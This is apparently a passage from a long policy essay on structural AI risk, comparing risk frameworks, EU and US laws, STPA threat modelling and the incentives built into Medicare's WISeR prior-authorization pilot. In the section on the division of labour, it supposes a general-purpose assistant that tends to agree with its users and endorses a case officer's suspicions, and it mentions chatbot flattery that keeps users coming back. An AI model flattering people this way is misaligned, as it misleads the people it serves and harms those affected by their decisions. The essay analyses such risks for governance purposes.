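Structural risk works poorly as a third category beside misuse and accident, because the same event can belong to all three, depending on which decision one examines. The concept is more useful for asking whether any given harm would recur if someone fixed the system but left the incentives unchanged.

A repair would have prevented most of the harm from Robodebt and the Uber crash. In those cases, the structural label matters mainly for preventing a similar scheme or a crash at another company. In the Dutch case, a corrected model would not have changed the ruinous repayment rules. Correcting crime data for the effect of patrols requires logs that police departments have little reason to keep. Facebook's engineers could have changed a weight in an afternoon, but the company's launch rule was an obstacle. In general, people should rely less on an operator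 to repair a fault when the operator gains more from it.

The table gives the most natural reading of each case under the four views, with the remedy that follows from it.

| Case | Structural view (Krueger) | Intent view (Byrnes, Bensinger) | Mixed-causes view (*Clarifications*) | Misalignment view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Known side effect of a savings target. Test promised savings independently. | Unintended at first, disputed after January 2017. Correct the calculation. | Incentives, poor legal work and some deception. Address each one. | Bad proxy. Use actual fortnightly income. |
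| Dutch childcare benefits | Known side effect of harsh recovery. Stop requiring fraud detection to pay for itself. | Unintended unless officials sought to harm foreigners. Remove the citizenship factor. | Incentives, prejudice and carelessness. Change the repayment rules as well as the model. | Model learned from past suspicion. Rebuild it or drop it. |
| Predictive policing | Forces gain from recorded crime. Change how cities judge and fund them. | Unintended feedback loop. Correct the data for patrols. | Incentives and missing patrol logs. Require logs and stop rewarding arrest counts. | Bad proxy. Measure crime with victim surveys. |
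| Engagement ranking | Revenue depends on engagement. Set rules for all large platforms. | Unintended at launch, disputed once staff had reported the harm. Test for harm before launch. | Incentives more than incompetence. Allow safety changes that reduce engagement. | Wrong objective. Change the weights. |
| Uber crash | Recklessness under pressure. Require approval before road tests. | Accident. Repair the software and turn the brake on. | Incompetence and incentives. Hire safety staff and end milestone bonuses. | Partial fit. Reset the braking limits. |

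## What AI risk frameworks and laws cover

Companies and governments use categories of risk to decide what to test, report and forbid, so a harm that fits none of them can go unexamined. Two systems like those in the earlier sections can be used to test these categories. The first is a welfare agency's fraud model, trained on past files, which flags every claim with more than a 5% chance of fraud. The agency suspends payments on flagged claims while it checks them. The second is the feed of a very large social media platform, which gives a comment 30 times the weight of a like. Both systems do what their operators want, and neither operator wants to hurt anyone.

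### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* includes structural risk by name, and Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2019 essay that made the case for the idea, is among its 30 authors. The paper deals with harms large enough to significantly damage humanity. It defines its four areas roughly like this:

- **Misuse:** a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
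- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend. "Knowingly" is very broad here and includes a bias that training left in the model.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm that the developer didn't intend, without knowing that it would.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

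The paper then sets aside the last two categories, mistakes and structural risks. It leaves out mistakes on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, already makes severe harm from human mistakes very unlikely and should work about as well for AI. It leaves out structural risks because there are many of them, each often needs its own approach, and the remedy is often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't create. People may also have to decide through politics what would count as a solution. According to the paper, its technical work should still help a little with structural risks, since regulators could demand more of AI models if developers knew how to train them to meet loosely worded requirements.

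These are sensible reasons for a technical paper to limit its scope. But the paper also describes the causes of structural harm as so drawn out that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them, which is harder to accept. Five years of warnings did little to stop Robodebt, because the people who could have acted on them had reasons to carry on.

The paper also warns that its areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". It groups risks by which remedies work on them, and a real case may belong to several areas or to none. The fraud model seems to belong to none:

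- The agency commissioned the model, so it isn't a user defying a developer.
- The model does what the agency intends, which rules out misalignment unless the model also discriminates. The paper counts a loan model that rejects too many minority applicants as misaligned, and the Dutch citizenship factor would presumably count too.
- The agency expects the false positives, so they aren't a mistake.
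- One government could end the harm by itself, so the harm isn't structural either, if a government counts as one actor.

The feed has a better claim to be structural, because a platform that stops chasing engagement may lose users to one that doesn't.

### Other ways to sort the same risks

"Systemic risk" is not a reliable synonym for structural risk, because its meaning changes from one document to the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the effects of widespread deployment and discusses two of them, changes in the labour market and risks to human autonomy, in about 12 of its 51 pages on specific risks. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and aims to complement work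 on other risks by other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. Both trial cases fall outside the report's scope because a model built only to score claims or rank posts isn't general-purpose AI.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, which are the gradual effects of AI on social, economic and political systems. It puts competition, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate in a separate list of "risk amplifiers", which make every other risk more likely and more severe. The separate list suits the trial cases well, because an analyst can link the agency's savings target or the platform's advertising revenue to the harm without deciding what kind of harm it is. The drawback is that an organisation that assigns a team to each category may assign nobody to the amplifiers.

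The AI Risk Repository, a database run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), codes each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. An outcome counts as intentional if somebody expected it while pursuing a goal. The agency expects its fraud model to produce false positives, so a coder could reasonably classify the resulting harm as caused by humans, intentional and arising after deployment. Harm from a criminal cloning a voice gets the same three codes. The codes therefore don't distinguish people who want a harm from people who accept it because they gain from it.

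The repository's list of topics is more helpful. Its 24 entries, distilled from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks, include competitive dynamics, the centralisation of power and governance failure. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate these 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The rounds ran from September to November 2025. "Structural risk" was not one of the entries, but two closely related risks were rated near the top.

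| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years, current practices | The same, with cost-effective mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The percentages deserve some scepticism because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, each expert rated only risks in their own field, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The highest severity scores are also too close together to rank. Still, these experts clearly didn't consider competition and concentrated power minor risks.

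The fall from 16.6% to 7% for competition is one of the largest in the study. It fits the earlier payoff tables, where a fairly small tax was enough to make both firms test their models. Saeri and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the experts thought such risks were easier to reduce or whether high numbers had more room to fall. They also deliberately left "cost-effective mitigations" vague, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

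The experts judged AI users and the affected public to be the most vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", such as governments and regulators. The study rates organisations that deploy AI separately from governance actors, but a government can be both, as when a public agency uses a fraud model.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

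The leading developers publish frameworks that set capability thresholds. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for AI that automates research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research combined with misalignment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

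None of these thresholds concerns what a deployer gains by using a model badly. Google DeepMind classifies harmful manipulation, which sounds closest to the feed, as misuse, where somebody exploits a persuasive model to do large-scale harm. Its framework mentions structural risks only as one of several dangers that might grow if AI sped up AI research.

The frameworks partly address the developer's own incentives. If Anthropic decides that the industry-wide risk from AI is high but goes ahead partly because rivals' systems would pose much of that risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and the trust that helps oversee it must both approve. Anthropic also recommends that developers with highly automated research prevent even their chief executives from bypassing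 the rules on internal use.

Google DeepMind's framework allows a similar argument with fewer conditions. When the company decides whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public, since its own release would then probably add little risk. This is reasonable for one release, but if every developer argues this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

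OpenAI's framework shows most clearly why slow harms are left out. A capability must meet five criteria before the company tracks it closely. The framework was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that an upcoming model had reached the highest cybersecurity threshold (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The criteria are for frontier models, but applying them to the trial cases shows which harms they exclude.

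| Criterion | Fraud model | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a causal path to severe harm | The path is clear, but the harm is probably too small | Possible through elections or public health, but disputed |
| Measurable: a test of the capability tracks the harm | No, because the harm depends on the threshold and the repayment rules | No, because the harm depends on the weights |
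| Severe: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No | Disputed |
| Net new: impossible with the tools of 2021 | No, since the Dutch model dates from 2013 | No, since Facebook changed its weights in 2018 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mostly no, since an agency can refund money | Mostly no, since a company can change the weights |

OpenAI could defend each of these criteria. Testing for a capability makes little sense if the test doesn't track the harm, and a company with limited staff should probably worry about pandemics before benefit letters. But the severity bar can miss harm that adds up across many systems. Robodebt's roughly A$1.75 billion in alleged debts was worth a little over US$1 billion, less than a hundredth of the bar. If 200 agencies each did US$1 billion of damage, they would together reach it, but a review of any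 single system would not show this.

The list of risks can grow under outside pressure. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and said it would address that risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). In May 2026 it published a second framework explaining how its practices meet Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). That framework includes harmful manipulation, most likely because the European code of practice requires it.

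### Two systems under five sets of rules

Suppose the agency and the platform operate in both Europe and the United States, so that each set of rules could apply.

| Rules | Fraud model | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 | No high-risk duties |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU Digital Services Act | Nothing | Yearly risk assessment, mitigation and outside audit |
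| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing |

The AI Act's high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The developer must manage the system's risks, check the training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. A public agency must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses the system. It must describe the process in which it will use the system, the people affected, the harms they are likely to suffer, and what it will do if those harms occur.

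Under these rules, an honest assessment of the Dutch model would have had to mention that a family's payments stopped when it was selected. This improves on testing the model by itself. But the agency writes the assessment and doesn't need anyone's approval, though it has to notify a supervisory authority of the result. It also doesn't have to state how much money it has promised to recover, or what it gains from a wrong flag.

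These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the list that includes benefits. Until then, an agency can start using a fraud model without meeting any of the requirements.

The EU AI Act might not cover a scheme like Robodebt even after 2027. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule. A legal definition needs a limit, or it would cover every spreadsheet, but this one may exclude a scheme that did more financial damage than most machine-learning systems are likely to do.

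Since February 2025, the Act has banned predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Software may still support a human judgement that already rests on objective, verifiable facts about a crime. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places, so police could keep using maps like PredPol's, which can sustain the feedback loop without scoring any individual. The ban probably wouldn't have covered Chicago's first list either, because it predicted who would be killed. The Act treats predictions about victims as high-risk, with the same postponed duties.

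In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the largest platforms' recommendation systems to the AI Act's high-risk list, but the final law left them out. The Digital Services Act already covered them. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" that come from the design, operation or use of their services, including risks to elections, public debate, children and mental health, and consider how their recommendation systems contribute. They must also reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover if they don't comply.

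Of the five, this law comes closest to dealing with incentives. Its preamble states that large platforms generally design their services to benefit business models that often depend on advertising. A platform must also assess these risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Facebook's 2018 change would probably have required such an assessment, but a platform can make hundreds of small adjustments to individual weights that probably wouldn't.

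The law is weaker on how a company decides what to fix. Mitigations must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, but a platform doesn't have to list the safety changes it rejected because they would have reduced engagement. Auditors can demand internal data, so they could find a launch rule like Facebook's if they looked for it.

The EU code of practice is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It uses "systemic risk" in another sense, to mean risks specific to what those models can do. It lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign it must also look for other risks to fundamental rights or society as a whole, and they can choose to include structural risks among these.

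California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrower definition. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be a listed type, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Robodebt meets almost no part of this definition. Its alleged debts would just about reach $1 billion if all of them counted as damage, but the harm came from hundreds of thousands of letters over four years, not from a single incident.

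New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works similarly. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Such deadlines suit events that happen on a particular day and are hard to apply to harms with no clear date, such as a feed making politics nastier.

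### When a division of labour is enough

Developers have a good answer to much of this. A company that trains language models can't change how a welfare agency recovers its debts, and its safety staff know more about testing for biological weapons than about benefit law. Saeri and colleagues similarly assign risks that arise from market structure and the distribution of wealth to competition policy, labour protections and other public governance "rather than developer safety teams". Aircraft passengers rely on manufacturers and regulators to inspect engines, and mandatory standards and liability give both a reason to do it well. Saeri and colleagues add that comparable arrangements for AI are new or don't exist yet.

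An AI law can reasonably leave a harm to another body if that body is responsible for addressing it, has enough power and information to do so, and doesn't profit from the harm. The EU's approach to social media feeds roughly meets this standard. The AI Act can leave out feed ranking because another law makes the European Commission responsible for it and gives the Commission access to data and the power to impose fines. The Commission also earns nothing from advertising on the platforms.

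The fraud model is a harder case, because the government that wants the savings also writes the rules and pays the inspectors. Independent bodies help, but they may act late. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawfully using nationality data, years after families had lost their homes. The fine also moved money from one part of the state to another, so it can't have done much to change what the tax authorities gained by finding fraud.

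Dividing responsibility between developers and deployers also fails when one company is both. OpenAI trains ChatGPT, runs it and measures how much people use it, so no separate organisation can take responsibility for flattery that keeps users coming back. A race between laboratories raises the same problem, because the developers themselves create the risk. Anthropic's rule about comparisons with competitors is therefore useful, although it applies only when the company admits that it is relying on the comparison.

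Researchers have split the work too. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety mostly tries to anticipate dangers from more capable systems, while AI ethics has long studied injustice and present harms. A language model rated how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. By those ratings, 95.4% of the papers did neither to any real extent, and only 59 made a serious attempt to connect the two. A paper about a narrow technical method often has no reason to discuss the other field, so the first figure sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that separate agendas can coexist usefully and help people with different priorities form broad coalitions, but they worry that some problems go unaddressed because they need both kinds of knowledge.

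Suppose the welfare agency replaces its fraud model with a general-purpose assistant that reads a claimant's file and advises the case officer. The developer has tested whether the assistant helps with weapons or commits sabotage, and the agency has checked whether it treats foreigners differently. But the assistant learned in training to agree with its users, and an officer with a recovery target asks it whether a claim looks suspicious. A safety researcher would recognise the assistant's tendency to agree, and a welfare lawyer would recognise the pressure to find debts, but it may be neither person's job to test the two together.

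## Building a threat model that includes institutions

Anyone testing the two together would need a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where people could stop it. Most AI threat models describe misuse by naming an actor, a capability and a route to harm, such as a fraudster, a cloned voice and a phone call to the victim's parents. Each part suggests a defence. Police can arrest the fraudster, the developer can refuse to clone a voice without consent, and a bank can hold large transfers to new accounts.

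The same form works badly for the officer with a recovery target who asks an agreeable assistant whether a claim looks suspicious. The actor is a public servant authorised to use the system, and the purpose, preventing fraud, is lawful and popular. The capability, reading a file and giving an opinion, is what the agency bought. Each answer does little damage, and the officer could defend it. The harm shows up only across thousands of claims. An analyst who fills in the form honestly will find no threat, and the usual defence of keeping the actor away from the capability would mean cancelling the project.

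Safety engineers know this problem well, because many disasters happen while authorised staff use equipment for its proper purpose.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who investigated the Therac-25 overdoses with Clark Turner, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for such cases. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a matter of control. People, rules and machines keep a dangerous process within limits, and a disaster happens when they fail to, whether or not any part has broken. The method has four steps, which Uber's fatal crash in Tempe can illustrate:

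1. **Name the losses.** The analyst lists what must not happen and the conditions that could lead to it. Here the loss is the death of someone on the road, and the dangerous condition is a car heading towards a person too fast to stop. If Uber had listed only its own losses, such as a failed demonstration, the rest of the analysis could have missed pedestrians altogether.
2. **Draw who controls whom, and with what feedback.** Arizona sets rules for Uber's managers, who set rules and shifts for the operator, who can brake the car. Information should travel back the other way. The operator watches the road, the managers check footage of the operator, and the state can ask the company for reports.
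3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** A controller can fail to act, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or carry on too long. An operator can fail to brake for a pedestrian, brake hard for nothing in heavy traffic, brake too late, or release the pedal too early.
4. **Trace why a competent controller would do this.** Controllers act on what they believe about the thing they control, and feedback keeps those beliefs accurate. The operator had grown used to a car that nearly always coped, and managers who rarely checked the footage could easily believe that operators were watching the road.

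The fourth step keeps the analyst from stopping at "human error". If a sensible person in the same position would have done the same, replacing the person won't help much.

Dobbe also co-wrote the paper that tested accident terminology on real cases. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. He mainly argues that safety is a property of the whole system of people, institutions and software, so testing the model alone can't establish it. The paper doesn't include an experiment, but other researchers have tried Leveson's method.

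For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who work on machine learning in industry about their first reactions to STPA and to an older method for examining how each of a system's components or process steps could fail. The interviews suggested that both methods could bring some order to inconsistent risk reviews but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani and colleagues, 2023) applied both methods to a text-to-image system. It found hazards in how development teams worked together, in the connections between models, and in how people used the product, even with little information about the model itself. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon then applied STPA to three kinds of system, from a simple linear regression to a generative model, and found that its main steps needed only a few adaptations.

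These studies are good evidence that STPA finds plausible hazards that a test of the model would miss. None of them tracked whether companies acted on the results, and the interviewees' worry about speed suggests that many wouldn't.

### Five questions about incentives

STPA is at its best when a controller is mistaken. If Uber's managers had watched more of the footage, they might have put the second operator back. But Facebook's managers in 2020 had excellent feedback from their own data scientists, and better information wouldn't have changed much. Leveson does discuss how cost pressure pushes organisations towards danger, but a busy analyst can complete all four steps without asking who benefits. Five questions make that harder to skip:

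- **Who gains from each kind of error?** The analyst should ask separately about false alarms and misses, because different people often gain from them.
- **Who pays for it?** Together with the previous answer, this supplies the costs for the threshold formula from the fraud example.
- **Who can appeal, and what does winning change?** Robodebt's victims could win at the tribunal, but the department went on averaging everyone else's income.
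- **Who could stop the system, and what would stopping cost them?** A minister may have the power to end a scheme but need its savings for the budget.
- **What happens to staff who object?** Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of Australia's Department of Human Services about Robodebt in 2017, and the scheme carried on for more than two years.

Evidence about incentives should come from contracts, budgets and bonus rules where possible, because asking managers whether they have an incentive to cause harm is unlikely to reveal much.

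Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, start further back, with what people in an organisation regard as a good reason. An "institutional logic" is a shared set of beliefs about this. Market logic justifies a decision by profit, for example, while professional logic appeals to expertise. Their method has five parts:

1. Identify the logics behind the choices that shape an AI system, such as who rates its answers.
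2. Check whether a secondary logic really limits the dominant one.
3. Ask how the system will disturb the field that adopts it.
4. Ask how outside pressure changes the organisation's own decisions.
5. Use a table that links each logic to typical risks and harms, then check which of them the particular deployment makes worse or prevents.

Almost any threat model would be better if it considered why an organisation employs professionals. A company may hire clinicians because their judgement limits what it does, or because they make its decisions look respectable. Sarkar and Faik call the first a hybrid logic and the second a hijacked one. In a real hybrid, the professional standard lasts, affects how the organisation evaluates its work, and comes with a credible way to settle conflicts.

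The table of harms is less useful. It links corporate logic to inequality, job insecurity, privacy violations and loss of autonomy, which fits so many companies that it hardly helps an analyst choose what to check. The worked example is a hypothetical university tutoring system, which Sarkar and Faik describe as only illustrative. The incentive questions are cruder, but an auditor can check the answers against a contract. The questions can miss harms that nobody gains from, such as those caused by Dutch officials' suspicion of foreign families. An analysis of beliefs is more likely to find such harms.

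### The terms of Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US public insurance program, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get permission before treating a patient. That changed in January 2026 for certain treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has assigned one technology company to each state and encourages the companies to use AI. The pilot is due to end at the close of 2031.

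CMS has decent reasons for trying this. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, which rewards doctors for doing more. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that the program spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Some of these services also injure people. When Medicare began requiring approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, an evaluation found no rise in emergency care, hospital admissions or deaths.

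The pilot works like this:

1. A doctor who plans a listed treatment, such as a steroid injection for back pain, sends the company a request. A doctor can skip this step, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.
2. Software can approve a request by itself. A refusal, which CMS calls a "non-affirmation", needs a review by a clinician whom the company supplies.
3. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient.
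4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The doctor can also go ahead with the treatment and appeal if Medicare won't pay.
5. The company earns a share of the treatment's average cost for each refusal that stands. It gets one payment per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits, and nothing if a resubmission or appeal succeeds.

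CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* adds that the agency audits decisions, lowers payments for slow or inaccurate ones, and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot. The document doesn't give the company's percentage. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, puts it at up to 20%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*.

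A rough calculation shows that wrong refusals can be profitable despite the safeguards. Suppose a treatment costs $1,000 on average. CMS first deducts a percentage for claims that Medicare would have denied anyway, say 3%, which leaves $970. If the company receives 20% of that, it earns $194 for a refusal that stands. Suppose also that a clinician's review costs the company $40 and each resubmission costs it another $60. When the company refuses a valid request, it makes $154 if the doctor gives up and loses $100 if the doctor resubmits and wins. Wrong refusals are then profitable on average as long as fewer than about 61% of doctors resubmit and win.

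For a $20,000 implant with the same review costs, the figure is 97%. The safeguards are much weaker for expensive treatments because the payment grows with the price while the cost of handling a resubmission stays the same.

The quality adjustment may not be large enough to fix this. Records that EFF obtained by suing CMS show low scores cut payments by only 5–10%. Ignoring review costs, a company that increased its surviving refusals by more than about 11% would earn more even after a 10% cut. The threat of losing the contract is much stronger, if companies believe CMS would carry it out.

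### Results so far

The best evidence on the pilot's effects comes from comparing health records in the six states with those elsewhere over the pilot's first six months. Patients received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected, and use of the other targeted services fell by nearly 20%, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was widest in the first three months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that use of untargeted services did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall.

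The researchers say they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may also have moved to other states or to hospitals. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that an Oklahoma farmer is considering going to Kansas to avoid the approval process. It also includes a New Jersey doctor's account of a patient who went to hospital for more expensive care before permission arrived.

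The launch went badly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington, that its "denial patterns" raised questions. It threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, in Ohio, whose online portal was more than six weeks late. Genzeon and another company, Zyter, mostly blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems.

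EFF reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review, compared with 92% nationally in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. These figures come from a Washington Post analysis cited in EFF's complaint, as summarised by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. Even a perfect reviewer might approve fewer than 92%, because CMS chose services it considers prone to waste.

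Doctors lose income when a company refuses treatment, and EFF is in court against CMS, so neither is neutral. CMS's own letters are harder to dismiss, but they are about paperwork and delays, and don't show that patients lost care they needed.

### Who controls whom

The losses to prevent include untreated pain or illness, injury from unnecessary treatment, and wasted public money. A list with only the last of these would make every refusal look like a success. The control structure looks roughly like this:

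| Controller | Controls | By | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | CMS | Laws and funding | Government auditors, complaints from voters and hospitals |
| CMS | The six companies | Contracts, pay, audits, correction plans | Company data, audits, doctors' complaints |
| Company managers | Software and reviewing clinicians | Settings, staffing, targets | Decision counts, payments, reversals |
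| Software and clinicians | Whether a doctor can count on payment | Approving or refusing | The patient's file, resubmissions |
| Regional claims contractors | Medicare's payment to the doctor | Paying or denying the claim | The company's decision, appeals |
| Doctors | The patient's treatment | Treating, waiting, referring elsewhere | The patient |

The companies learn very little about the patients they refuse unless the doctor resubmits or appeals. If the patient gives up, the company hears nothing and keeps its payment. CMS plans to monitor broad outcomes such as hospital admissions and deaths, which could reveal a serious overall problem but not individual wrong refusals.

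The incentive questions add a second table, because gains and costs depend on the type of error.

| | Refusing treatment that meets Medicare's rules | Approving treatment that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The company, if the refusal stands, and Medicare's budget | The doctor or supplier who bills for it |
| Who pays | The patient, and the doctor's office that handles the paperwork | Taxpayers, and any patient whom the treatment injures |
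| Who can appeal | The doctor or patient, once Medicare denies a claim | Nobody, so CMS has to catch it |

The right to appeal is limited because it applies only to denied claims. Someone must first provide the treatment without knowing whether Medicare will pay. Resubmitting is safer, but it takes staff time that a small practice may not have.

CMS can remove a company, though it would then need another reviewer for that state. Congress can end the whole pilot. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee has approved a spending bill that would cut off the pilot's funding, and Hanson notes that the stopgap law keeping the pilot going expires on 11 December. Staff may object, but the reviewing clinicians work for companies that earn money from refusals. An analyst would need to ask what happens to a clinician who approves far more requests than colleagues do.

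### Three scenarios

The following hypothetical scenarios describe how harm could arise under these terms. Nothing published so far shows that any of the six companies behaves this way.

**Uncontested refusals count as correct.** A company wants to make its software more accurate, so it needs to know which past refusals were mistakes. Its engineers label a refusal as a mistake if a resubmission or appeal succeeded, and label all others as correct. But large hospitals with billing departments contest most refusals, while small practices often don't. The software gradually learns to refuse more requests from small practices, because its mistakes there are rarely discovered. The engineers are competent but rely on a poor proxy, and their managers see measured accuracy and revenue both rise.

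A useful indicator would be the share of uncontested refusals that outside clinicians judge, without knowing the company's decision, to have met Medicare's rules. CMS should compare that share between small and large practices. The remedy is to make wrong refusals unprofitable even when no doctor complains. If auditors check 2% of refusals, each wrong one they find should cost the company at least 50 times what the company earned by refusing, or $9,700 for the $1,000 treatment.

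CMS could instead pay a flat fee per request, much as it pays its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews. That would remove the reward for refusing, but automatic approval would become the cheapest way to earn the fee, since only refusals need a clinician. Auditors would then have to check approvals as well. Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready, so a company can operate that way for a while.

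**It is cheaper to be late.** A company earns nothing from a request it hasn't decided, so it has no direct reason to cause delays, but it does save money by employing fewer reviewers. If being late costs at most 10% of its revenue, and the extra staff needed to meet the deadline would cost more than that, the company does better by being late. Its managers may sincerely intend to hire more people next quarter. Meanwhile, some patients wait in pain, and others give up or go to an emergency department.

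The indicator here should be the time from the doctor's first request to treatment, including the slowest cases and the patients who are never treated. The company's response time isn't enough. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that the 72-hour limit applies only to the company, and that requests sent through a regional contractor can take longer. In April, Washington hospitals told their state association that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

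One remedy is to treat a request as approved once the deadline for the whole process has passed. The company could then no longer earn anything from it, and the patient could go ahead with the treatment. Some unnecessary treatment would be approved whenever a backlog built up, so CMS might want to exclude suppliers it already suspects of fraud.

**Savings appear before the evidence on health.** CMS can measure a fall in spending within months, but the effects of a missed operation may take years to appear. Officials who need to show results point to the savings and extend the program to more services. By the time researchers find that some patients got worse, the budget depends on the savings, and reversing the expansion would look like a new expense. The Australian government came to depend on Robodebt's forecast savings in a similar way.

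EFF published a June 2025 planning document that lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions to CMS's WISeR model, though CMS has not decided to include them. In April 2026, CMS postponed two of the model's original services to allow more time to prepare, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

Before it adds a service, CMS should check whether patients who would probably have received a listed treatment now use more painkillers, emergency care or surgery than similar patients in other states. The remedy is to set the condition for expansion in advance and have someone with no interest in the savings judge whether the pilot has met it. The law that created CMS's innovation centre already allows it to expand a pilot nationally only if it expects no loss of quality, or no rise in spending where quality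 improves. CMS could apply the same condition to each new service within the pilot.

### Where to stop

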